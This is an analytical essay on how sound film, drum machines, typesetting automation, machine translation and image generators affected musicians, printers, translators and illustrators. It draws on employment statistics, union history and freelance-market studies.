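The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose Washington for its second study because it believed the Depression had affected the city less than any other of its size. All the cinemas there had sound by the middle of 1930. Most of the musicians kept their jobs until October, when a new agreement between their union and the theatre owners took effect. Theatres for white audiences then cut their musicians from 178 to 70. Sound also reduced the number in theatres for Black audiences from 23 to 2. The combined loss was 64%,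 compared with 50% nationally, despite the city's milder slump. The difference makes sense if sound was the main cause, since every Washington cinema had converted and about 40% of the country's had not.

The strongest evidence comes from the recovery. By 1936 attendance was almost back to its peak and the industry employed more people than in 1929, but the musicians' jobs did not return. In 1950, by Leiter's count, theatres of every kind, including opera houses and Broadway, employed 4,085 musicians, who earned $7.1 million that year. In 1929 theatre musicians had earned almost $1 million a week.

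The Depression probably had more effect on what happened to the musicians next. About a year after the October 1930 agreement, the Bureau of Labor Statistics followed up on 101 white musicians who had lost theatre jobs in Washington. Eleven had full-time work in music and 19 had part-time work such as teaching or radio. Another 21 had changed occupation, 20 had left the city, and 22 had found no job, including 9 who had nobody to support them. The Bureau could not find the other 8.

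Investigators visited about 50 of them at home. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at a theatre for $10, plus $15 for writing its advertisements, and later became an assistant manager elsewhere at $40. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week at the organ to $16 in a department store. A man who had been studying law while he played started work as a lawyer a week after his dismissal and preferred it, though he earned less. Most of the others wanted to go back to music.

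Musicians in other countries fared no better. In Scotland, the union's Glasgow secretary recorded 70 unemployed musicians in September 1929, when 14 cinemas had sound. A year later, only 27 cinemas still lacked sound, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work, according to Izod's *Screen Tests*.

### Session musicians

Session musicians play on other people's recordings and earn a fee for each session. From the 1970s onwards they faced competition from several machines. A drum machine plays electronic drum sounds in a programmed pattern. A synthesiser generates tones electronically, so one keyboard player can stand in for a string or brass section. A sampler records a short sound, such as a single violin note, and replays it at any pitch.

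Drummers were the most exposed, because a steady beat is the easiest part of music to automate. Hal Blaine, who had played on 42 number-one songs, told the Los Angeles Times for *Beat at their own game*, an article from about 2003, that the constant calls of the 1960s and early 1970s had dried up in the following decade, as drum machines arrived and musical fashions changed. Another session drummer, Jimmy Bralower, found that one early machine, the Roland TR-808, could produce rhythms he couldn't play. He learned to program it and became the person New York producers called for drum programming, though some asked to leave his name off the album.

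A displaced drummer, unlike a displaced cinema organist, could therefore get the new job, but there were fewer such jobs than drummers. The machines also changed what listeners wanted. The producer Rick Rubin told the newspaper that hip-hop had given audiences a taste for a perfectly regular beat. A producer might then choose the machine even if a drummer cost nothing.

The best-known measure of the early loss is a survey by the AFM's New York branch, which found 40% fewer players on recording contracts in 1983–84, according to *The only thing constant is change* (Pawlo, 2024). Pawlo, a woodwind player who used to work for the branch, recalled the survey forty years later in a members' opinion column and gave no starting year for the comparison. If the starting year was in the late 1970s, the decline would include the effects of a slump in US record sales around 1980.

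The recording business, however, was expanding. The Los Angeles Times' *Record Studios Face the Music* (1988) reported that Los Angeles had between 125 and 175 professional studios, up from 50 or 60 in 1979 and 15 in 1969. The manager of one of the oldest thought the city was recording more music than ever. Wally Heider, a retired studio owner, said that film scores once played by a 60-piece orchestra were now played by "five guys with keyboards" and perhaps one live drummer. The growth did not make studio owners rich either, because competition had cut their hourly rates by up to 30% in ten years, equipment cost several times as much, and many performers had begun to record at home.

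US revenue from recorded music, not adjusted for inflation, rose from about $3.8 billion in 1983 to $14.6 billion in 1999, then fell to about $7 billion by 2013, according to the Recording Industry Association of America. The 1980s and 1990s therefore resemble the early years of sound film, with fewer musicians working in a growing business. After 1999 the business shrank too, which makes it much harder to tell how many jobs musicians lost to machines.

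Musicians in Los Angeles earned $50 million from recording sessions in the late 1990s and $15.5 million in 2013. The figures come from the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, which campaigns for workers, as reported in Hypebot's *LA Studio Musicians Income Fell 68%* (2015). Recorded-music revenue halved over roughly the same period, so weak sales could explain much of the decline.

Another part went abroad, as film producers took their scores to cheaper orchestras. *The Viability of the American Federation of Musicians in the 21st Century* (Weissman, 2019) names Budapest and Bratislava as two of the places that gained. These producers still hired human players, so the synthesiser did not cause those losses. Residual payments also made Los Angeles expensive, since its musicians received about 1% of a film's later income from sources such as home video. In 2014 the Los Angeles branch tried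 to offer a producer a 75-piece orchestra for 25% more pay up front and no residuals, but the national union cancelled the session. I know of no study that divides the $34.5 million between machines, weak sales and foreign orchestras.

Union membership is an even less reliable guide. The AFM had over 300,000 members in the mid-1970s and 65,000 to 70,000 by 2019. Weissman attributes much of the fall to causes other than recording technology. Courts ruled that nightclub musicians were independent contractors, which weakened the union's hold on clubs. Bands of three to five people replaced dance orchestras of fifteen to twenty. Many younger musicians book their own shows and own their recordings, and see little reason to join.

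### AI-generated music

An AI music generator turns a written description into a finished recording, so the client doesn't need a composer or players. Library music, ready-made pieces that television producers and advertisers license, is an obvious candidate for early replacement. Such music had already replaced many commissions before AI arrived. Pawlo fears that AI, combined with the hundreds of thousands of pieces already in digital libraries, could replace much of the remaining work for composers and performers. The New York branch has set up a committee to find out what is happening.

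The evidence so far consists mostly of such expectations. Today's composers, many of whom are freelancers, have no equivalent of the 1931 tax records. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023), a paper that introduced a music-generating model, left open whether demand for cheaper music would make up for the composing work lost. Even if it did, current composers might find the new skills hard to learn, or might not want to learn them.

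Extra demand seems more likely from some buyers than others. A small firm that could never afford original music for its advertisements may now order some. But a listener who pays a flat monthly fee for streaming pays no less when a song costs less to make, and has no more hours to listen. Many services also divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays, so a generated track that attracts listeners reduces the payments to everyone else, even if no musician has lost a commission to it.

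### From hot metal to the office desk

For more than four centuries, compositors set type by hand, one letter at a time. The Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in 1886, let an operator type at a keyboard while the machine cast each line from molten metal. One operator could do the work of several hand compositors. Printers in the 1890s hoped that the growing volume of print would create enough work for the people the machine displaced, and the economist George Barnett, who studied the change in the early 1900s, concluded that it largely had. Newspapers grew thicker and cheaper, and the extra pages still required operators to set them.

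Later machines removed that need in stages. Phototypesetting, which spread from the 1950s, replaced hot metal with images of letters on photographic paper. A fast typist could do the keyboard work, but somebody still had to retype each article, cut up the columns and paste them into pages. During the 1970s newspapers installed computer terminals on which reporters wrote their own articles, and the text went straight to the typesetting machine. Publishers called this "capturing the original keystroke". From 1985, desktop publishing software let a designer or an office worker lay out whole pages and print them on a laser printer.

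The Linotype still needed a typesetter for every line of type. Once reporters set the type as they typed and designers arranged the pages, a publisher could print twice as much without any typesetters.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' industry profile *Printing* describes the end of this process in 2006. Desktop publishers had taken over some of the work of prepress staff, who prepare pages for the press, and printers' customers were taking over more of it. Printing firms employed 41,000 prepress workers, 18,000 graphic designers and 8,000 desktop publishers that year.

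For the change over time, a column in the trade outlet WhatTheyThink, from about 2008, compiled government figures for the previous twenty years.

| US workers | 1987 | About 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepress trade shops | 70,000 | 25,000 | −64% |
| Book, magazine and other publishing | 176,000 | 300,000 | +70% |
| Graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 | +40% |
| Freelance graphic designers | 4,000 | 90,000 | +2,150% |

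These figures mostly count workers by industry rather than by occupation. The first row includes platemakers but omits typesetters who worked directly for newspapers and printers. The government also changed its industry categories in 1997, and the 1987 figure for freelance designers looks too low to be complete. But the changes are large, and they fit Bessen's finding that the number of typesetters fell while the number of graphic designers rose sharply. About four-fifths of the growth in graphic design was among freelancers, so a typesetter who moved into design often gave up a regular wage.

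Employment in commercial printing as a whole rose from about 600,000 in 1987 to nearly 830,000 in 1998, then fell to just under 600,000 by the end of the period. Comparing only the first and last years would show little change, even though typesetting firms had lost almost two-thirds of their staff.

The column attributes the fall after 1998 to desktop publishing, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists imports and the Internet. The column also suggests that the 230,000 printing jobs lost in ten years nearly match the 250,000 jobs gained in publishing, design and advertising in twenty. The periods differ, and the totals can't be used to tell whether former printers got any of the new jobs.

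### What the unions won

Musicians and printers had the same complaint in the early years of sound film. A labour statement in *Unemployment in the United States* mentioned both, along with telegraph operators and steelworkers, and argued that "individual wage earners have paid the social costs of technological progress". Musicians and printers both had strong unions, which tried very different remedies.

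The musicians first tried to keep their theatre jobs. *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010), an article in the New York branch's magazine, Allegro, reports that strikers in St. Louis won seven weeks' full pay in 1927 for cinema musicians who had nothing to play because the films had recorded scores. Existing contracts protected other players for a while, but *Labor Troubles* notes that many expired every 31 August.

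Some branches wanted members to stop recording for films. Joseph Weber, the AFM's president, refused because he expected the studios to hire good players away from the union. He chose an advertising campaign against "canned music" instead. It cost nearly $1 million over two years, and more than three million people sent in coupons to support live music in theatres, but they kept going to sound films. By 1931 Weber admitted that a musicians' strike could no longer close a single theatre. The New York branch picketed cinemas in 1936 and 1937 and won nothing lasting.

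James Petrillo, who succeeded Weber in 1940, had long argued that musicians were unlike other displaced workers because they made the product that replaced them. On 1 August 1942 AFM members stopped making records. Petrillo's main target was radio, where stations played records instead of hiring bands. In a Gallup poll, 73% wanted the government to take legal action against the strike. The government tried, but the courts ruled that the strike was a labour dispute and declined to stop it.

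Record companies held out at first. They had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press anyway. The union proposed a fee on every record, paid into a fund for unemployed musicians, and the companies objected to supporting people they had never employed. Decca signed in September 1943 and was soon recording almost all the new songs. RCA Victor and Columbia resisted for another year, until shellac supplies improved and their artists began to leave. The violinist Jascha Heifetz gave up an exclusive contract with RCA Victor to record for Decca. Petrillo turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt to end the strike, and the two companies gave in during November 1944, 27 months after it began.

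The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or between 0.7% and 2.5% of the price. About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay it. The union had to spend the money hiring musicians for live performances and could use no more than 5% for administration. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act outlawed funds under a union's sole control, and Petrillo called a second recording strike on 1 January 1948. The strike led to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which still pays musicians to give free concerts, as *Dream machine* (2026) recounts. Weissman found in 2019 that record companies' payments into the fund had greatly decreased.

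The fund created work for musicians, but it did not compensate people in proportion to their losses. Someone who had left a cinema orchestra for an office job in 1931 had no claim on it. The fund also began more than a decade after most of the theatre jobs had gone.

*Dream machine* treats Petrillo's settlement as a model for AI. It argues that workers do better when they tax a new machine than when they try to ban it, and cites the British Musicians' Union's 1982 motion to ban synthesisers as a failure. Petrillo did end up with a tax, but he won it through a ban. His ban worked because record companies could not make new orchestral records without his members, whereas synthesiser makers did not need the British union's members.

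Typesetters had the same kind of power for longer. When the Linotype arrived, their union, the International Typographical Union, accepted the machine and insisted that trained printers operate it at union rates. It later built a training centre to prepare members for phototypesetting and computers. According to Eisen's 1986 article *Union response to changes in printing technology*, retraining stopped being useful once reporters could set type by typing their stories. From then on, the union tried to save as many jobs as it could and get the best terms for printers who had to leave.

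Its most famous success came in New York in 1974. The local branch had already shown its strength in a 114-day strike that stopped the city's main newspapers in 1962 and 1963. Under an eleven-year agreement, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* won the right to automate their composing rooms, and about 1,800 printers received lifetime job guarantees. The newspapers could then reduce their staff only as printers retired, died or took buyouts. The *Times* set its last pages in hot metal in 1978.

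The agreement protected existing typesetters at two newspapers. It neither saved the occupation nor was meant to, and it offered nothing to young people who might have become printers or to typesetters at firms without such a contract. But it came much closer than the musicians' fund to replacing what the people it covered stood to lose. They kept their jobs and wages, and the publishers paid for this out of savings they could not have made as smoothly without the union's consent.

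Historians and union members disagree about whether printers could have won more. In the interview *As the Ink Fades*, Neuschatz, a typesetter and union organiser in the 1970s, blames the union for adapting too slowly. In 1985 the sociologist Michael Wallace argued that American printers and journalists had weakened themselves by organising in separate unions, and that British unions had been more farsighted. Eisen, research director of the journalists' union, replied that British printers had held off the new technology only because they were still strong enough to do so.

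Events soon supported Eisen on that point. In early 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his British newspapers to a computerised plant in Wapping, east London, and refused to bargain with the printers' union. The printers picketed the plant, but most journalists crossed the picket line, and the newspapers came out without the printers. At the end of that year the International Typographical Union, founded in 1852, merged into the Communications Workers of America.

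## Translators and illustrators

Unlike cinema musicians and newspaper typesetters, many translators and illustrators have no employer. They sell single jobs to a range of clients, so when a machine takes over part of their trade, they get fewer orders or lower fees for the same order rather than being dismissed. They also have no union that could stop the work, which many of the musicians and typesetters had.

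Translators have competed with free software since at least 2006, when Google launched Translate, which it released as a phone app in 2010. The service now handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Translating that much at 2,500 words a day would take about 20 million full-time professionals, so most of it must be text that nobody would have paid a person to translate. Only the smaller part that people did pay for matters to translators.

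### Jobs that were never created

The Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared the growth of translator employment across 695 US local labour markets with local interest in Google Translate after 2010. They summarised the study in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025). Translator employment growth was lower where people took up Google Translate faster. According to Coconote's lecture notes on the study, each 1% rise in use reduced employment growth by 0.7 percentage points.

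A simple comparison of this kind could mislead. A city with many new immigrants might search for translations more often and also hire more interpreters, which would hide any harm to translators' jobs. In a city whose exporters were struggling, firms might dismiss their translators and use the free tool to save money, which would exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, the method that Hampole and colleagues applied to companies' past recruiting. The variable must change how much people use Google Translate but affect translators' jobs in no other way. The researchers also ran placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where machine translation should have made no difference. An apparent effect there would mean that something else was influencing the results. The negative relationship held up in both checks, though no test can prove that an instrument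 affects jobs only through the use of Google Translate.

In an essay on the study, Frey calculates from its estimate that the United States added about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than expected without machine translation. The country had about 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, so the occupation was roughly a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Those 28,000 jobs are a different kind of loss from the cinema musicians' jobs. Suppose an occupation has 50,000 workers and would have grown to 80,000, but a machine holds it at 52,000. That leaves 28,000 jobs missing, yet employment has risen and no employer need have dismissed anybody. The losers are mostly people who would have become translators but did something else. Few of them know it, and many may be just as well off. Existing translators can still lose pay, because slower growth means fewer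 offers and less room to ask for a higher fee. Counting the 28,000 as redundancies would overstate the harm to individuals, but looking only at the rising total would miss the weaker demand.

The national number is also less certain than the local pattern, because it depends on the assumption that places with little use of Google Translate show what would have happened everywhere without it. Translators can also do written work for clients elsewhere. If a translator in Ohio loses a client in New York, a comparison of local markets will understate the damage.

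Machine translation also affected other workers who use foreign languages. Frey reports that job advertisements for speakers of Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese became less common in areas that used machine translation heavily. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering.

Evidence from vacancies in other countries was more reassuring. In the OECD working paper *Not lost in translation*, Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023) tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, explains in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* that demand stayed broadly stable, even though Google introduced neural translation, a large improvement in quality, during those years. The share of these advertisements requesting AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6% in the EU countries studied. Both studies can be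 right, because a national total may hold steady while the areas that adopt a tool fastest fall behind the rest, and stable demand can still be lower than it would have been without the tool. The vacancy data also omit one-off commissions, which clients don't advertise as vacancies, and this is a serious gap for translators.

### Employment and pay up to 2026

US figures count interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, in the same occupation as translators, who work with text. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 18,600 employees in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 47,950 in the May 2011 edition. Employment grew only 9% over the next decade, to 52,170 in May 2021, and was 51,560 in the May 2023 survey.

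A broader count also includes the self-employed. The trade publication Slator gives the official figures for 2016 and 2023 in two separate articles. O*NET OnLine gives the 2024 figure, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the 2025 figure.

| Year | Employees | All jobs, with the self-employed | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,600 | – | $32,590 |
| 2011 | 47,950 | – | $44,160 |
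| 2016 | – | 68,200 | $46,120 |
| 2021 | 52,170 | – | $49,110 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 | $57,090 |
| 2024 | – | 75,300 | – |
| 2025 | – | 73,900 | $60,170 |

The total fell by 4,400 jobs, or 5.6%, between 2023 and 2025, and the self-employed share fell from 32% to 28%. The number of self-employed people fell by about a sixth, from about 25,100 to 20,700. The number of employees stayed at about 53,200, so payroll data alone would have shown no decline. The split is approximate because the percentages are rounded, but almost the whole decline was among the self-employed.

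According to the Financial Times' 2026 newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of US translators rose steeply until around 2010, when Google Translate took off and growth nearly stopped. The number has fallen over the past five years as AI translation improved, and translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. The newspaper describes the fall in numbers as marked, but the official employer surveys for 2021 and 2023 show a fall of only 1%. Part of the 20% drop in share therefore probably reflects job growth elsewhere in the economy.

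Relative pay has fallen more clearly. The median US interpreter or translator earned 25% more than the median worker in 2016 and 18% more in 2025. Wagedex, a site that compiles the official wage data, calculates that the occupation's median pay rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. According to the Financial Times, translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. The official comparison uses medians, and a small number of very high earners raises the average wage well above the median, so translators can earn less than the average but more than the median worker.

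These wage figures show stagnation and a slow loss of standing for the employees they cover. Michigan Public (2024) was fair to report two years ago that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened. The bureau still expects employment to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, partly because it judges that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. But clients may still choose machine translation over a better human translation if they find it good enough for the price.

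### Post-editing

In post-editing, a machine produces the first draft of a translation, and a translator compares it with the original and corrects it. Post-editing had become the dominant way of producing translations, according to a 2024 market report cited in Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?*

Agencies, which connect clients with freelance translators, pay a lower rate for post-editing because they expect it to go faster. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles English television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in that field had cut their rates per word by about half.

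A translator who produces 500 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $50 an hour. At 5 cents a word, the translator must post-edit 1,000 words an hour to earn the same. If the realistic speed is 800 words an hour, hourly pay falls by 20% to $40, even though productivity has risen by 60%. A subtitler on Čermoch's new rate would have to work 3.3 times as fast to maintain the same hourly pay.

Whether translators can reach such speeds depends on how thoroughly they check. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the newspaper that careful post-editing is two or three times harder than translating, because the translator has to question both texts at once. Working faster risks letting errors through, and errors are harder to spot in a fluent machine translation.

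Translators' total income can fall even if the volume of translation grows. In China, close to 30% of translation tasks now go to the client without human work and about 40% go through post-editing, according to an industry report that Fan (2026) cites in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. If the remaining 30% still earn the full rate, post-editing earns half of it, and tasks are equally large, translators earn on average half as much per word sold as they used to. The market would then have to double in volume for translators as a group to earn what they did before.

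The Chinese figures also show why headcounts are a poor guide to how translators are faring. The industry's output fell in 2025 while the number of people working in translation rose by 0.9%, to about 6.87 million, so more people were sharing less money. The output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so it understates the whole market. Four translators told the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) that high-end written work paid 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017, while 150–200 yuan is now common and some low-end jobs pay 30 or 40. They said that from 2024 agencies cut rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time, and some stopped paying for repeated characters.

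*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) blames translators' poor working terms less on machine translation than on how companies use it, with platforms imposing badly paid post-editing on translators who have no say. A translator who chooses when to use a machine draft can keep some of the time it saves. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the agency treats the machine's text as nearly finished and hires someone to fix it. Fatsea, in *Behind the Screen*, notes that some translators welcome the help because it leaves them more time for creative passages, while others miss being more deeply engaged by writing a translation themselves.

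Post-editing resembles the case in Autor and Thompson's theory where a machine takes the expert part of a job and people with less training can do the rest. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are replacing them. In China, beginners used to learn on cheap, simple jobs, but Huxiu's interviewees said that clients now want experienced translators for the work that is left. In both accounts, which are based on small numbers of interviews, the old route from simple jobs to well-paid expertise is closing.

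Some companies already skip human post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine's output. Post-editing may therefore be a stage on the way to full automation, as operating a Linotype was for printers.

### Freelancers in the statistics

A freelancer's income is the number of jobs multiplied by the average fee. An illustrator with ten commissions a month at $400 each earns $4,000. If commissions fall by 30% to seven and the fee falls by 20% to $320, monthly income falls by 44% to $2,240, a larger loss than either change would cause alone.

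An illustrator who keeps working but earns half as much does not count as unemployed. The US household survey counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. People without work count as unemployed only if they were available for it and, in most cases, had looked for a job. Payroll surveys leave out the self-employed, and redundancy figures cover only people laid off by an employer. Tax records would show the lost income, but only after a delay and often combined with income from teaching or a partner's job. An official count of the self-employed can show people leaving altogether, as the US translator figures do, but it does not measure the drop in income among those who stay.

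Online marketplaces such as Upwork fill part of this gap because they record each job as clients post it and freelancers complete it. Researchers usually study them using difference-in-differences. They measure how work changed in an occupation exposed to a new tool and subtract the change in a less exposed one. If translation jobs fell by 12% and construction design jobs by 3%, the estimated loss would be 9 percentage points.

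The first such test for translators used Google's switch to neural translation, which reached different languages on different dates. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* compared transactions on a freelance platform for languages that had switched and languages that had not. According to a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, routine translation fell by 13–20%, while creative work that required more adaptation did not change. Prices hardly changed, so freelancers on the platform lost income because they received fewer orders, whereas the agency translators described above lost it because their rates fell.

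Translation work fell a second time after ChatGPT's release. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) matched translators on a platform with similar freelancers in construction design, 2,276 workers in all. The number of translation jobs the translators accepted fell by 9.0% relative to the comparison group. Translation's share of their work also fell by 5.7 percentage points, so some of them were doing other work instead.

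Studies of the jobs clients post show larger declines. Teutloff and colleagues, whose work del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise, sorted about three million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 by skill. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell to 20–50% below its previous trend, with the steepest falls in short jobs. Total demand on the platform kept growing. According to Oxford Internet Institute data cited by the Financial Times, new translation projects on the main marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years to late 2024.

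The 9% estimate is smaller than the 50% estimate partly because it covers less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Another reason may be that some translators leave the market, so those who remain each lose less work. If ten translators share 100 jobs and two quit when the total falls to 70, the other eight have an average of 8.75 jobs each, so their workload falls by only 12.5% while the number of jobs falls by 30%. A third study in the same review found that the number of active writers and translators fell after ChatGPT's release, but more slowly than the number of jobs, so competition for each job increased.

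Freelance marketplaces carry a small part of freelance work, tilted towards the short, cheap jobs that clients can most easily hand to a chatbot. A client who leaves the platform to hire the same translator directly appears in the data as lost demand. AI may also affect the comparison group, because displaced translators might start bidding for its jobs. These studies are good evidence that AI reduced demand for freelance translation, but much weaker evidence of how far a typical translator's income fell.

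### Interpreters and specialists

Spoken and specialised work has held up better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for American Sign Language interpreters to grow because more deaf people are using video services that connect them with an interpreter during a call. Median pay for interpreters and translators in 2025 was $63,000 in hospitals and $74,320 in government departments, both above the median for the occupation. In the Chinese industry report, 73% of clients still needed in-person interpreting and 60% needed written translation. Fan also quotes a translation dean who says no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation.

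Anna, who runs a translation company in China and gave Huxiu only that name, moved into medical work. Her company earned 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017, and top clients who hire it directly now pay up to 8,000. But its yearly income, at 600,000–700,000 yuan, is still slightly below the 700,000–800,000 it made before the pandemic. AI subtitles have replaced interpreters at many small and medium-sized events, and interpreting orders have fallen by 20% or more overall, according to the article. Specialising has worked for some experienced people, but it is hard for a subtitler with no medical training, and day rates would presumably fall if thousands did it.

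Employment of US interpreters and translators has fallen 5.6% in two years, which is too small a decline to call a collapse, and the median employee still earns more than the median worker. Theatre musicians, by comparison, lost half their jobs over two years. Freelance written translation is much closer to a collapse, as online projects fell by almost half and some agencies cut rates by 50% to 70%. Because the official occupation includes interpreters, its total can barely change even when subtitlers suffer severe losses.

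Whether the sector grew is less clear. Frey puts the US translation industry's revenue at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021. That is a 10% increase, but consumer prices rose by about 18%, so the industry shrank slightly in real terms. Meanwhile, the number of words translated rose enormously, mostly through free services. Direct sales of machine translation were worth only about $1.4 billion worldwide in 2025, according to an estimate that Colliander quotes from the BBC. The gains from cheap translation went mainly to the people and firms who use it, so statistics for the language industry are a poor measure of those gains.

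### Image generators and freelance work

Image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, months before ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore test whether freelance image work fell when these tools arrived, separately from any effect ChatGPT had on writers.

Hui and colleagues used employment histories on Upwork to measure ChatGPT's effect on freelancers. After its release, freelancers in writing-related services had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less than those in less exposed occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report similar effects on design and image freelancers after the release of image generators. The writing freelancers' earnings fell by more than their number of jobs, which implies that their average job paid about 3% less. Counting only completed jobs would have missed over half of the lost earnings.

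Demirci and colleagues grouped job advertisements on a large platform by content and found that image generators reduced postings for image creation by 17%, a result that *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) also cites. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more, so the average advertised fee could rise simply because there were fewer low-paying jobs. Losing those jobs hurts people who are starting out or filling gaps between larger commissions.

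Evidence is mixed on whether talent protects illustrators. Lysyakov and Viswanathan studied a website where clients hold contests for logo designs and pay the winner. When the site introduced an automatic logo maker, many lower-tier designers left because it took over the simple contests. Higher-tier designers moved to complex contests and kept their opportunities. But Hui and colleagues found that highly rated freelancers also lost work and earnings after general-purpose image generators arrived, though not all of these results were statistically significant. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have done worse. The findings could differ because a logo maker replaces one cheap product, while a modern image generator can imitate a skilled illustrator's style for any brief.

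The detailed marketplace results mostly end in 2023, and image generators have improved greatly since. Interviews are more recent, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who find clients through online platforms. Of the 11 in design and media, 10 used AI for work and 7 said it was replacing jobs, tasks or demand. One graphic designer, Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can make one in at most 15 minutes. A designer who works that fast could serve many more clients, but clients can also use AI to make logos themselves.

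### Asking the illustrators

US statistics group illustrators with painters and sculptors, so there is no official count of illustrators as clear as the one for translators. The main source on illustrators' incomes is therefore surveys, and the people who respond are rarely typical.

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, translators and illustrators, surveyed its members about generative AI. About one in sixteen responded (787 of roughly 12,500). Among illustrators, 26% said they had lost work to AI and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. The figures for translators were 36% and 43%.

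With so few replies, it matters who chose to respond. Suppose one illustrator in sixteen answered. The true share who had lost work could then be anywhere from under 2%, if none of the others had, to about 95%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much. A member who had just lost a client to an image generator had more reason to fill in the form than one who had noticed no change, but illustrators who had already given up and let their membership lapse would not have received it.

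A larger British report appeared in January 2026. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* says that it draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, including musicians, photographers and performers. The Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators and other organisations published it to campaign for new rules on AI. It has no single response rate because it combines evidence from several professions. According to Publishers Weekly, 86% of the authors surveyed said AI had reduced their earnings and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable.

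The 2026 report gives the same four percentages for illustrators and literary translators (26%, 36%, 37% and 43%) as the 2024 survey. The newsletter AI Sidequest was already quoting that survey in May 2025. The report almost certainly reuses the 2024 responses, so its figures don't independently confirm the earlier survey or show what had changed by 2026.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, designers, animators and tattooists, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited 35 participants at a convention or through artists they trusted, and 343 through social media. Those recruited through social media had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, which kept out impostors. But the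 invitation spread from one artist's network to the next, so nobody knows how many people saw it, and the response rate can't be calculated.

| Effect of generative AI | Share of artists who reported it |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Less secure work or clients | 75% |
| Disruption to job or business | 61% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter deadlines | 33% |

About 99% of the sample disliked AI, and 85% never used it in their work. The researchers warn that a survey advertised as a study of AI's effects on the workplace tends to attract people with strong and negative views. It is therefore more telling that 43% reported no clear effect on their income. Many more artists reported fewer opportunities than reported lower earnings, perhaps because existing clients stay for a while after new ones stop coming, or because opinions about AI influenced the answers about opportunities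 more than those about money.

A few artists had gained. One illustrator and printmaker said the spread of AI images had brought in more customers who valued handmade work. Another kept a select group of clients, many of whom came partly because the artist did not use AI. Many conventions ban AI art from their stalls and publishers often forbid it, while advertisers use more of it. About 17% of respondents felt positive about AI's effect on the future of their career, but only 1% said it had helped their career growth so far.

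The most favorable figures come from a worldwide survey of 1,500 illustrators by the directory Hire an Illustrator, which covers the years up to 2024. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers. Children's publishing still looked strong. Many illustrators were selling prints or taking private commissions, and a growing number were also doing other work on the side. The survey's author, Darren Di Lieto, said that income growth had dropped and that many struggled to earn even as much as before.

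This sample was also self-selected, with no meaningful response rate, and it probably leans the other way from the survey of AI's opponents. People who have left illustration do not fill in an annual survey of illustrators, and their absence alone can raise the median. If five full-time illustrators earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, the median is $40,000. When the two lowest earners go part-time or quit, the median becomes $50,000, though nobody's pay has risen. If this were happening, one would expect rising pay for full-timers and shrinking pay for part-timers, but the same pattern would appear if established illustrators were really doing well.

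AI is not to blame for every lost commission either. In the comments below the article, one veteran recalled that by 1995 advertising agencies were asking their salaried art directors to make pictures on a computer instead of paying illustrators. Bob Staake survived earlier slumps in his 50-year career by moving between magazines, books, greeting cards and animation, but he no longer knows what to advise young illustrators. Illustration was already losing some of its markets, so it would have had bad years in the 2020s even without AI.

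The evidence does not yet justify the word "collapse" for illustrators as a whole. The best-designed studies found that postings for image work fell 17% and earnings fell around 5% in the first year or so. Later surveys suggest that the decline has continued but do not measure its size. The damage may be far greater for freelancers who made their living from quick logos and cheap commercial images than for children's book illustrators with a regular publisher.

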